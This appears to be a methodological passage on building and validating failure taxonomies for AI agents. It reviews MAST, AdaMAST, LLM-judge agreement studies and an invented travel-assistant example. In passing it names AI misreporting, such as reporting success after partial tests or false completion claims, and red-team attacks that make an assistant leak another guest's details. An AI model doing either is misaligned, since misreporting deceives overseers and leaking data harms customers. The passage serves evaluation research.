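The third test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each task by each of three agents. A program had to choose one attempt without knowing which had succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks for which it chose a successful one:

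| Agent | Average attempt | Selection without a taxonomy | MAST | AdaMAST | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 61.8% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 61.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | 86.5% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The abstract for the ICML conference version of *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* gives 89.9% accuracy and a 15-percentage-point gain in the same phrase, but the two figures come from different agents. ForgeCode reached 89.9%, a gain of 8 points, while Claude Code gained 15 points.

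AdaMAST beat MAST by four, three and one tasks, differences that could all be due to chance. The larger gains over an average attempt show that selection works, but the team's further experiments suggest that the wording of the categories contributes little. With a taxonomy written for OlympiadBench, the selector matched or slightly beat its results with the one written for command-line tasks. Cutting the command-line taxonomy from 44 categories to 5 left the selector's accuracy on Terminus 2 unchanged at 73.0%.

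The selector also uses simple features of a transcript, such as the number of errors, and learns which ones predict success. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the selector contributes much of the gain.

In a related experiment, the team asked language models to predict whether a run had succeeded. Giving them a taxonomy to read did little harm. But when the models had to check the TheoremQA runs against each category before answering, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successful and failed runs) dropped by 13 to 24 percentage points. They found real slips and wrongly concluded that the run had failed. An LLM judge that labels failures should therefore not also use those labels to decide whether the task succeeded.

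The same experiment tested whether a short taxonomy can replace the transcripts it came from. On Terminal-Bench, the smaller of two models had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when given a taxonomy and 0.84 when given the 40 transcripts used to create it. The researchers count this as successfully replacing the transcripts, but the model also scored 0.84 without either the taxonomy or the transcripts.

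### One system or many

The downstream tests reasonably support giving agents some structured account of their failures. They give weaker support for writing a new account for each system, since AdaMAST never clearly beat MAST. A tailored taxonomy may still be worth having for other reasons. For example, an engineer can do more with "reports success after running only some tests" than with MAST's broader *No or incomplete verification*.

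A team that revises its taxonomy this way has to relabel before it can compare early and late counts. The OlympiadBench taxonomy went from 36 categories to 16 as the search changed the agents and AdaMAST revised the list.

The researchers applied one fixed version of the taxonomy to the original system and the three redesigned ones. This makes the counts more comparable, but some categories presuppose parts that not every system has. *Checker final answer incorrect* occurred eight times with AdaMAST's design and never with the others. The MAST-guided design could not fail this way because it had no checker, only a solver, a refiner, a voter, a finaliser and an output generator.

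General lists, by contrast, can be reused across experiments. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems that adapt how their agents work together, uses MAST's 14 modes to describe failures across its experiments. But a mode that describes a failure in one setting can describe correct behavior in another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a taxonomy for agents that work for different people and hold private information. If a customer's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent, it should keep the customer's maximum budget to itself. MAST would count this as *Information withholding*, but in this setting the failure would be revealing the budget.

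A table maps each mode in that taxonomy to its nearest equivalent in MAST and marks whether the two are the same, the new mode is a more acute form or has a different meaning, or MAST has no equivalent. A team could do the same with its own categories, using the specific ones to choose repairs and the general ones to compare systems. It would have to settle the mapping before looking at the counts, because moving one common category to a different group can change which system appears better.

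## Compositional Collapse: a category whose rate depended on the measuring procedure

The order in which a program tests its categories can change which failure appears to be most common. Beesetty (2026) discovered this in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* while checking an initial result that Compositional Collapse was the most common failure mode on maths problems in all twelve language models tested. Much of that result came from the measuring procedure.

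### Four categories and a fixed judge

The models solved school-level word problems from a public multilingual benchmark. The 22 problems had only eight distinct structures, because many differed only in their numbers. Each problem came in nine of the set's eleven languages. Beesetty dropped 60 records in which the test software had failed, leaving 2,316 solutions, of which 1,546 were wrong.

An LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, read every solution together with the question and the reference answer. It decided whether the answer was correct and looked for evidence of three failure modes, quoting the relevant passage or writing "none". A fourth category took whatever was left:

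- *Compositional Collapse*: the model notices or invents a required part of the problem, then drops it or misapplies it as a whole.
- *Reasoning Drift*: the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that carries through the rest of the solution.
- *Format Instability*: the output breaks a required structure. This applied to only two of the problems.
- *Mismodeling*: the residual category.

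The judge could quote evidence for several failure modes in one solution. A simple program then gave each failure a single label by testing for Collapse first and stopping at the first match.

### The first match takes the label

Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant for the price of five nights at a hotel that charges €80 a night for the first three nights and €60 after that. The correct total is €360. The assistant writes:

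> The rate falls to €60 after three nights. The first three nights cost 3 × €80 = €240. The other two cost 2 × €80 = €160, so the total is €400.

The assistant mentioned the lower rate and then ignored it, which is Collapse. Its first two steps were also correct, and the third introduced an error that carried into the total, which is Drift. The program gives the failure whichever of these two labels it tests for first.

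The judge quoted evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 real failures (50.1%), and 761 of those had evidence for only Collapse and Drift. The definitions make this overlap likely, since noticing a detail is usually a correct early step and dropping it is a later error.

When Beesetty reran the program with Drift first, Drift became the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. The program can run its three evidence tests in six orders, and Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% across them. Mismodeling's position doesn't matter because the program assigns it only to failures with no evidence for any other category.

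The higher figure is the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, and the lower figure is the share with evidence of Collapse alone. Format Instability never accounted for more than 0.9% of failures, so Collapse's share is always within about one percentage point of the higher figure if the program tests for Collapse before Drift, and of the lower figure if it tests for Drift first.

The order also affects comparisons between models:

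| | Collapse's share, tested before Drift | Collapse's share, tested after Drift | Failures with evidence for several categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 51.6% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | about 11% | 38.7% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | 90.2% | about 18% | 72.3% |

(The approximate figures come from subtracting the last column from the first, since nearly all the overlap involves Collapse.)

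Neural-Chat has the highest share of Collapse among the twelve models when Collapse comes first, but Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest share when Drift comes first. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and its failures had by far the least overlap between categories. They may have been easier to classify, or Claude Sonnet 5 may have read its own solutions differently from those of other models, and the study can't show which.

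Keeping every label is one way to avoid the problem. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, does this, though like MAST it reports shares of labels rather than shares of runs. Annotators can also mark every category that applies and then choose a primary one. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators did so with four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the primary category was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.62.

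A team that needs a single label should choose it by a rule about the failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) assigns each failure to the stage where the evidence shows the defect entered or, if the evidence doesn't show this, to the stage where the defect first became visible. This rule would place the hotel error in the third step, but it wouldn't settle the choice between Collapse and Drift, because both begin there. The codebook would need another boundary rule, for example that Drift doesn't apply when the model's error is to ignore a condition it has already stated.

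### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

To check whether people would find the same failures as the judge, Beesetty had one native speaker of each of the eleven languages review solutions, 179 in total. The reviewers saw the question, the reference answer and the solution, but not the judge's verdict or the category's name. They decided whether the final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

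The reviewers and the judge almost always agreed on whether an answer was correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932 on 178 solutions. On the category, kappa was only 0.093. That comparison covers the 142 solutions that the reviewers had marked wrong:

| | Reviewers: Collapse | Reviewers: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
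| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 72 of the 142 failed solutions, or 51%, when chance alone would give 46%. The judge found Collapse in 66% of the 142, and the reviewers found it in 37%.

Such low agreement could mean that the category was too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applied it differently from people. To separate these explanations, a second native speaker of each language rated the same 142 solutions without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The second reviewers marked 21 solutions as unclear. On the other 121, the two rounds of reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, so people could apply the category fairly consistently, but neither round's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094.

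Leaving out the 21 unclear solutions doesn't explain the difference. If all of them count as "not Collapse", agreement between the two rounds is 0.650, and if all of them count as Collapse, it is 0.467.

Checking the judge against another model would have been misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the judge's prompt, reached a kappa of 0.333 with the judge on those 121 solutions but at most 0.090 with either round of reviewers. Some of the agreement between two models may come from faults in the prompt they share.

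### The same judge with the reviewers' instructions

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word and had it grade the 142 solutions again. This time it could answer "unclear", and it did so for 26 of them, including 15 of the 121 that both rounds of reviewers had labelled. That left 106 solutions for the final comparison. Kappas are directly comparable only when they cover the same solutions:

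| Agreement on Collapse between | Solutions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with original prompt and first reviewers | 142 | 0.093 |
| Judge with original prompt and first reviewers | 121 | 0.074 |
| Judge with original prompt and second reviewers | 121 | 0.094 |
| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Judge with original prompt and second reviewers | 106 | 0.147 |
| Judge with reviewers' instructions and second reviewers | 106 | 0.636 |
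| Judge with reviewers' instructions and first reviewers | 106 | 0.537 |

The new instructions raised the judge's kappa with the second reviewers from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 solutions. The model was the same, so the original prompt probably caused most of the disagreement.

It is less clear that the judge now does almost as well as a person. Its score of 0.636 is close to the reviewers' 0.659, but the judge's score covers 106 solutions, while the reviewers' also includes 15 that the judge found unclear. Removing those 15 also raised the original prompt's score, from 0.094 to 0.147. The paper doesn't report how well the reviewers agreed with each other on the 106. A quarter of the 142 solutions had been excluded by then because either the second reviewers or the judge called them unclear, and a team that counts failures can't simply leave such cases out.

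Beesetty identifies four differences between the two sets of instructions:

- The judge's definition covered parts of the problem that the model "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only noticing.
- The judge had to look for evidence of every failure mode in every solution, which may encourage it to find something. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers.
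- Only the reviewers had an example.
- The judge's prompt told it to grade against the reference answer.

The reviewers' instructions also allowed "unclear" and didn't name the category. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it doesn't show which differences mattered. A team would want to know, because adding an example takes almost no extra work, while asking a separate question about each category could require many more calls to the judge.

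Other experiments confirm that a better codebook helps, but they also show that models don't always follow its definitions. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open models classify events in political news. The average F1 across categories was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when examples and boundary rules were added. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries, without changing any definitions, changed 21.2% of the labels in a subset of 312 examples. Order can therefore affect the judge model's output as well as the program that picks a label afterwards.

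Models can also follow a category's name over its definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached each definition to a different category's name. On news reports about protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in about 11% of cases and kept to the original labels in 56%. Mistral-7B is a small model, and Claude Sonnet 5 may follow definitions more closely. Still, a judge trained on many other uses of the word "deception" may not apply a codebook's narrower definition of it.

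Both rounds of human reviewers saw the same example, in which a model calculates a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. The example may have led them all to the same narrow reading of Collapse. Their agreement shows that people can apply this definition when given this example, but nobody established which labels were correct.

It would be useful to reverse the experiment and give people the judge's original prompt. If they also found Collapse in two-thirds of the failures, the prompt would be the problem whoever used it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this kind. Two people who didn't help create the reference labels work from the model's instructions, and the researchers use those people's errors to estimate how much of the model's error comes from ambiguity in the task.

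### A clause lost in translation

In the reviewed sample, the judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers. When Beesetty split the results by language, nearly all of this gap came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Reading the problems revealed a cause other than judge bias against less widely used languages.

One problem asks what percentage of some puppies have spots. In English, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies have spots and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots". A model that reads these translations correctly will answer 99 out of 900, or 11%. The same words are missing from the problem's other version, and all twelve models scored zero on both versions in these two languages.

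The judge often treated this as Collapse, because the models mentioned Ibrahim's puppies but didn't count them as spotted. It gave that label to 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions in the sample, while the first reviewers gave it to 4 and the second reviewers to 8. One of the second reviewers wrote, without being asked, that the model had counted no spots on Ibrahim's puppies because the question didn't mention any. So at least some of the supposed reasoning failures were correct answers to a faulty question.

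The faulty translations explain only part of the gap. Without this problem, the judge found Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the first reviewers, but leaving it out also removes 25 solutions in languages whose translations were intact. Removing only the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions leaves 67 Collapse labels from the judge and 48 from the reviewers, a ratio of 1.40. By that measure, the missing words explain about half of the excess. Kappa was only 0.180 after Beesetty removed the whole problem, so the judge and the reviewers also disagreed about which solutions showed Collapse.

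Beesetty had already compared the numbers in each translation, which exposed other faults. For example, one Chinese problem said that all the apartments in each complex were vacant, instead of eight, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. This check couldn't detect the missing "with spots" because every number was still there, so someone had to read the text to find it.

Agent tests can have similar faults. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs in which people have labelled the agent and step responsible. In 26 of 58 runs from one system (45%), the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

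For these runs, the human annotators mostly blamed an agent other than the one the filter stopped. The blamed agent may well have made a mistake earlier, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong. But they don't record the crash, and MAST has no category for it. If a codebook has a separate category for faults in the test itself, such runs needn't count against the agents.

### Four checks and the study's limits

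Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Change the order in which the program tests the categories. This uses the judge's existing verdicts and needs no new labelling.
2. Report how many failures have evidence for more than one category.
3. Have people review a sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample from six languages showed almost the same rate of Collapse for the judge (62.1%) and the reviewers (58.6%), because the first reviews to arrive were for the languages in which models did best.
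4. If the judge assigns a category much more or less often than people do, find the items responsible before reporting the difference as a bias.

The paper also stresses the value of a second human review. With only one review, Beesetty would have concluded that the category itself was flawed.

The study is small, and its only author, Beesetty, both devised the taxonomy and reviewed the Telugu solutions in the first round. All the problems are school maths from one benchmark. Each language had only one reviewer per round, so the effect of a strict reviewer can't be separated from the effect of a difficult language. The 179 solutions also included extra cases that the judge had flagged, so the rates among them don't estimate the rates in the full set.

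These limits mostly affect the comparison with people. The result about test order is more secure because it follows directly from the judge's evidence for all 1,546 failures. How much order would matter in another taxonomy depends on how often its categories overlap.

### A judge that mistakes mention for use

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) also found a judge that applied categories too often. GPT-4o labeled 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed whether new open-source projects had succeeded in their trial period. It marked which of six themes each email used to evaluate a project. On a test set of 120 emails, its F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across themes. One of the researchers then checked 60 flagged emails for each theme and found that 8% to 53% of the flags were wrong, depending on the theme.

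Some errors came from misreading the definition. The theme *Mentor Engagement* covers judgements about how well a mentor supported a project, but GPT-4o also flagged emails that only mentioned a mentor. It also flagged cases where people discussed a criterion without applying it, for example by arguing about whether the foundation's policy required something. A judge of agent transcripts could make the same mistake with the label "deception" if an agent writes, "I shouldn't say the tests passed, because I haven't run them."

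The test set showed little sign of this, probably in part because the researchers had included extra emails with each theme. Suppose a judge finds 90% of the emails that have a theme and wrongly flags 4% of the others. If 40% of the emails have the theme, 94% of the flags are right. If only 4% have it, 48% are right, even though the judge's error rates are the same. Most failure modes are rare, so a test set with many examples of them can make a judge look much more precise than it will be in use.

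The researchers then had GPT-4o reread the flagged emails for the four worst themes, with instructions that described the known errors. The estimated F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for *Mentor Engagement*, from 0.52 to 0.69 for a theme about a project's technology and market, and by 0.04 and 0.05 for the other two. These estimates partly rely on the same emails in which the researchers had found the errors, so the gains could be smaller on new material. Rereading only the flagged emails also can't recover any that the judge missed the first time.

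### Other taxonomies tested with independent raters

Agreement on failure categories varies widely. One of the best results is in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), where two raters sorted 30 judging errors into seven categories and agreed on 29 (kappa 0.957). The paper attributes this to categories that describe concrete, observable behaviour. The sample is small, but other studies support the explanation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) finds that experts agree more easily on failures with visible evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures that require judging how the agent was thinking.

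Agreement is also lower on categories than on outcomes when no LLM judge is involved. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different communities, people agreed on whether answers were correct with kappas between 0.59 and 1.00. On 13 types of error, kappa was only 0.41, even with partial credit for near matches. The guidelines left room for disagreement over whether a model had hallucinated an answer or named the wrong thing of the right kind. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), two annotators agreed 78% of the time on average, but only 65% on the cause of a failure.

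Models have even more trouble than people naming a failure mode. *ATBench* (2026) is a set of agent transcripts, some unsafe, with 14 failure modes. Human agreement on the failure mode was 67.3%, but the best model chose the right one for only 16.5% of unsafe transcripts. Models were much better at deciding whether a transcript was unsafe, with a top F1 of 76.7%.

Clearer rules may improve agreement. Li and colleagues got a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, then refined the codebook and its boundary rules. Later, a second annotator chose among 65 failure types without seeing the earlier labels, and kappa was 0.65 on 150 failures from GitHub and 0.72 on 80 from research papers. MAST's kappa was higher, at 0.88, but its annotators had rewritten the definitions together.

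High agreement between people also doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge will apply the categories the same way. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) studied whether compressing a model changes how it reasons. Two people sorted 300 solutions into six categories with a kappa of 0.906. All 21 disagreements were over whether a correct answer showed enough reasoning. They agreed perfectly on "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error carries through otherwise correct steps. But when two LLM judges labelled a separate sample, they agreed on none of the 36 solutions in that category.

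One of those judges labelled all 30,000 solutions in the study. Based on its labels, Oladri and colleagues report that Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8% of one model's wrong answers to almost none after compression. They say they have less confidence in this category, but the fall is still one of their main findings. It could reflect a change in the model or in how the judge labelled its answers. Comparing the judge's labels with the human labels for the 300 solutions, separately for each category, would be a more direct test than using a second judge.

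## What the cases share, and a procedure for building a taxonomy that supports decisions

The cases differ in who wrote the labels, who merged them and what the result was for:

| Case | Who wrote the labels | Who merged them | How researchers measured agreement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmarking sites | Anyone who saved a page | Nobody | Stability of tag shares | Finding pages again |
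| Anthropic's red-team data | Crowdworkers | Nobody; researchers wrote a separate list of tags | Fleiss's kappa on attack success, none on tags | Describing a public dataset |
| Aegis 2.0 | Twelve annotators | The research team | Raw agreement | Training guard models |
| Error analysis | One expert | The same expert, with a language model's help | None | Choosing what to fix and test |
| GitHub reports on open models | Users, then annotators | The research team | Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators | Advice for developers and users |
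| MAST | Six experts | The same experts | Cohen's kappa after joint revision | Diagnosing multi-agent systems |
| AutoTraceGT | A language model | The same model with another prompt | Similarity of repeated codebooks | Explaining and predicting failures |
| AdaMAST | Language models | Language models | Kappa among models, then with experts | Feedback for improving agents |
| Compositional Collapse | One researcher | A program with a fixed test order | Kappa between a judge and two rounds of people | Comparing twelve models |

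Outside the bookmarking sites, someone usually had to decide which descriptions belonged together, and the published accounts often give little detail about how they did it. The agreement figures also tend to cover easier judgments than choosing a category, such as whether an attack worked or which of three broad areas a failure belongs to.

The procedure below is meant to avoid these weaknesses. Its running example is the travel company from earlier, which reads 300 transcripts of its assistant, collects about 400 notes with some 140 distinct labels, and ends up with nine categories. The example and its figures are invented, but the calculations work the same way on real figures.

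### State the decision first

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that 30 didn't identify how the researchers had arrived at them. Its own method begins with who will use the taxonomy and for what. The designers use this purpose to derive a "meta-characteristic", a general property that every category must follow from.

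Their example is a taxonomy of computer platforms. Buyers who care about processing power need categories based on attributes such as memory and processor speed, while buyers who care about how they will use the computer need categories based on its interface and how many applications it can run at once. The computers are the same in both cases, so a designer couldn't decide which taxonomy to build by looking at them more closely.

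The travel company repeatedly has to decide which failure to fix next and whether to replace the assistant with a new version. Its taxonomy's meta-characteristic is "something the assistant did that someone here could change". A note that the hotel was noisy therefore doesn't belong in the taxonomy, even if it explains why the customer was angry.

The company also writes down in advance that it won't release a new version if it cancels bookings without consent more often than the current one. The team therefore needs a separate category for such cancellations, and enough transcripts to measure a fairly rare event.

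### Sample so that the rates mean something

The team draws its 300 transcripts at random from all of last month's conversations, so a failure's share of the sample estimates its share of that month's conversations.

Many studies sample only failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, took 500 software-repair tasks, kept the 329 on which at least one of three tools had failed, and built a taxonomy from a random 150 of those. This finds failure modes efficiently, but the resulting percentages apply only to tasks with a failure. A mode that appears in 10% of the sampled tasks would appear in about 6.6% of all tasks (0.10 × 329/500), if it never occurs on a task that all three tools solved.

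Red-team samples can't be converted this way. Suppose attackers get the assistant to reveal another guest's details in 40 of 200 attempts. That 20% success rate depends on how skilled the attackers were, how long they persisted and which tricks they repeated. To estimate how often this happens in deployment, the company would also need to know how many real conversations contain a comparable attempt. At the same success rate, the estimate would be 0.002% if one in 10,000 did and 0.2% if one in 100 did. The red-team transcripts don't show which is closer, so the company reads them to discover categories but keeps them out of its 300.

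Pooling groups of unequal size can also mislead. In Yu and colleagues' study of user reports, 449 of the 705 failures (64%) came from the Qwen models, so the pooled shares mostly describe Qwen's users. In Beesetty's comparison, the judge found Compositional Collapse 1.81 times as often as native speakers did in the pooled sample, but 1.38 times as often when each language had equal weight.

A team that oversamples a small group needs to weight the results by each group's share of traffic. Suppose Portuguese conversations are 5% of traffic but make up 100 of the 300 transcripts, and a failure occurs in 12% of the Portuguese transcripts and 4% of the others. The unweighted rate is 20/300, or 6.7%. The rate in real traffic is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.4%.

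The size of the sample determines which failures the team is likely to see at all. If a failure occurs in a share $r$ of conversations, a random sample of $n$ misses it with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 transcripts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it. With 300 transcripts, the chance falls to 5%. If the failure is severe enough to stop a release, a 37% chance of missing it is too high.

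### Collect the notes independently

A customer service manager, an engineer and a contracts specialist each read 100 transcripts. They write one note for every failure they see, including failures that follow from an earlier one, and attach the passage that shows it. They don't see each other's notes or any suggestions from a language model until they have finished. Husain and Shankar require something similar for the first 30 transcripts, but this team applies the rule to all of them because it wants each reader's own vocabulary.

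The team also gives 30 randomly chosen transcripts to a second reader with a different background. It leaves those extra notes out of the 400, since they would count the same failures twice, and uses them to see what each reader overlooks. In one conversation, the manager noted only that the assistant had asked for the travel dates twice, while the engineer saw that it had also looked up the wrong booking.

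### Separate behaviour, harm, cause and severity

According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, researchers classify multi-agent failures by the part of the system that broke down, by the stage of execution or by the causal lifecycle. A single failure can be classified in all three ways. MAST keeps the stage separate from its list of modes. As *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* explains, each mode is listed with the stage at which it typically emerges (before, during or after execution), so annotators don't have to choose between "late failure" and "incorrect verification".

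The travel company gives every note four fields. For the refund conversation they contain:

| Facet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | States cancellation terms that no source supports |
| Harm | Customer loses €340 |
| Cause | Policy lookup timed out and nothing retried it |
| Severity | High: the customer lost money and can't recover it |

The behaviour field is compulsory. When a note contains only "Customer out €340", someone opens the transcript and adds what the assistant did. Each of the 400 notes then describes one behaviour, and the team can count them on a single list.

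The cause field may be set to "unknown", and often should be. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, warn against asking programmers at which stage of development a defect entered the software. They regard the answers as an opinion survey, and prefer to record what the programmer changed to fix the defect. For the refund conversation, the team can record the timeout because it appears in the server log. Until someone tests it, the team can only guess whether the timeout made the assistant invent the terms.

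Separate facets make failures easier to count, but the other benefits of arranging categories along separate axes are less certain. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* compared AdaMAST's three-axis taxonomy with a flat list. The three-axis version scored 3.3 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was statistically conclusive.

### Merge labels by what the transcripts show

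Two people who wrote none of the notes now sort the 140 labels, grouping those that mean the same thing. They work separately and don't see each other's groups. They also don't see who wrote each label, because they might otherwise defer to the contracts specialist on anything involving a refund.

Measuring the two sorters' agreement over all pairs of labels is misleading, because nearly all of the 9,730 possible pairs (140 × 139 / 2) obviously belong apart. Suppose one sorter puts 610 pairs together, the other puts 540 together, and 460 of these are the same. They disagree on 230 pairs, so they agree on 97.6% of all pairs, but on only 67% of the 690 pairs that at least one of them put together. The 67% figure is a better guide to whether another team would merge the labels in the same way.

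The 230 disputed pairs involve 26 labels, and the team reads the passages behind each label's notes. It groups "made up the refund policy" with "invented cancellation terms" because they describe the same behaviour. The manager used "wrong refund info" when the assistant misread a policy, while the engineer used it when there was no policy in the transcript. The team therefore divides that label's notes between two groups, which it could not have done from the wording.

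The sorters can agree on a merge and still be wrong, because both can misunderstand a label in the same way. Both left "double booking" as a single label, but one reader had used it for an assistant that made the same reservation twice, and another for a hotel that had sold too many rooms. Checking all 400 notes against their quoted passages, at half a minute each, takes a little over three hours, which is justified for a list that may guide the company's repairs for a year.

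The note "Another Lisbon" goes back to its author, who explains that the assistant tends to invent terms when a lookup fails. The note then goes in the group for invented terms, and the suspected link with failed lookups goes on a list of causes to test.

This leaves 34 groups.

### Estimate what is still missing

Six of the 34 groups contain a single note. The Good–Turing estimate uses such groups to estimate the chance that the next note will describe something the team hasn't seen:

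$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{\text{groups seen once}}{\text{notes}} = \frac{6}{400} = 1.5\%$$

If many groups have only just appeared, others have probably not appeared yet. With 400 notes on 300 transcripts, 1.5% of notes is six notes, so at most about one transcript in fifty shows a new kind of behaviour.

The merging has to come before the estimate. Of the 140 original labels, 88 occurred only once, so the estimate without merging would be 88/400, or 22%, which mostly reflects different wordings of the same thing. Merging too much makes the estimate too low. If the team had put everything into three huge groups, it would be zero.

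The formula also treats the notes as independent draws from one population, but notes on the same transcript aren't fully independent, since one bad lookup can lead to several failures. Six is a small number, and a different random sample might easily have given three or ten. Above all, the estimate covers only failures that these readers would notice in this kind of conversation.

As another check, the team decides in advance to read 20 more transcripts and finds no new kinds of behaviour in them. This is weak evidence, because if new kinds appeared in 14% of transcripts, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 14%.

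Even that holds only because the team fixed the 20 beforehand. A team that keeps reading until it gets 20 in a row with nothing new has many chances to get such a run by luck. If the true rate stayed at 14%, it would have about an even chance of finding one in 100 transcripts. Practitioners' rules for stopping when nothing new turns up have this problem.

Nickerson and colleagues list further conditions for stopping. For example, the last round should not have added, merged or split any category, and every category should contain at least one object. The travel company ignores the second condition for one category. Its red-teamers showed that the assistant can reveal another guest's details, but this happened in none of the 300 random transcripts. The company keeps the category because it wants to report "none in 300" before a release.

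### Divide a category only where the parts need different actions

A list of 34 groups is too long for people to apply reliably, and some of the differences between them don't matter to anyone. "Asks for the dates again" and "asks for the email address again" are different behaviours, but the team merges them because the same engineer would fix both by making the assistant keep track of what the customer has said.

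"Hallucination," by contrast, is split because its notes cover failures with different remedies. Some are about invented refund terms, which can be addressed by supplying the policy or having the assistant admit that it doesn't know. Others are about an assistant that claims to have sent an email, where the software could check whether the email tool ran before letting the assistant confirm anything.

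IBM tried this rule on software defects in the scheme that Chillarege and colleagues describe. The programmer who fixes a defect chooses its type by what the fix involved. An *assignment* defect takes a few lines of code, such as setting a missing initial value, while a *function* defect requires a formal design change. Each type is associated with a stage of development, so a function defect points to the high-level design even if it is found in the last week of testing.

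The mix of defect types can therefore suggest an action that the total number of defects doesn't. In one component, function defects had risen to almost half of all defects by the final period. That high share suggested reviewing the design, whereas a growing total would naturally lead to more testing. IBM already knew that this component had a troubled history, so the example shows only that using the categories would have led to a sensible recommendation.

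In another case, classifying memory corruption defects in IBM's MVS operating system showed that timing problems triggered only 12.4% of them. Engineers had thought timing triggered most of them, which would have justified testing on many hardware configurations. The most common trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of what the software allows, and inspecting the code for these could find more of the defects at the same or lower cost.

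In another case, the scheme changed what a team did. Reviewers of a design had found no interface defects by checking compatibility with other products, although the product interacted with many of them. This could have meant an excellent design or a poor review. The reviewers had no experience with the other products, so IBM started a second review. The empty category was informative because the team knew what it expected to find.

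These pilots have no comparison group, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between programmers. Still, they provide better evidence for tying categories to action than most failure taxonomies do, because they show specific decisions that depended on the mix of categories.

Chillarege and colleagues' list grew from five types to eight when IBM moved from the first pilot to larger projects, which had problems the pilot lacked, such as parallel processes and mistakes in combining code from many people. They allow two types to be merged if both point to the same stages and nobody needs the extra detail. The travel company similarly allows a merge if the same people would do the same thing about both types and nobody needs the extra detail.

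A team doesn't have to classify everything from the start. *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, a later case study that uses the IBM scheme's triggers, calls it a common misconception that such an analysis needs the full scheme. The travel company could begin by classifying behaviour and severity, and add causes when its engineers start repairs.

The final list has nine categories. After the team relabels all 300 transcripts, the counts are:

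| Category | Transcripts | Rate | 95% interval | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 84 | 28.0% | 23.2–33.3% | Engineers, conversation memory |
| Missing answer | 63 | 21.0% | 16.8–26.0% | Prompt writers |
| Ignored condition | 51 | 17.0% | 13.2–21.7% | Prompt writers and model trainers |
| Misread source | 36 | 12.0% | 8.8–16.2% | Contracts staff, who can simplify the policies |
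| False completion claim | 27 | 9.0% | 6.3–12.8% | Engineers, tool checks |
| Unsupported terms | 20 | 6.7% | 4.4–10.1% | Engineers, policy lookup |
| Unconfirmed action | 12 | 4.0% | 2.3–6.9% | Engineers, confirmation step |
| Exposed guest data | 0 | 0% | 0–1.3% | Security team |
| Other | 13 | 4.3% | 2.5–7.3% | Whoever reviews the codebook |

The company decides to add a confirmation step before it works on repeated questions. Repeated questions are the most frequent failure, but according to the harm field, they waste only a little of customers' time, while most of the 12 unconfirmed actions caused somebody to lose a booking.

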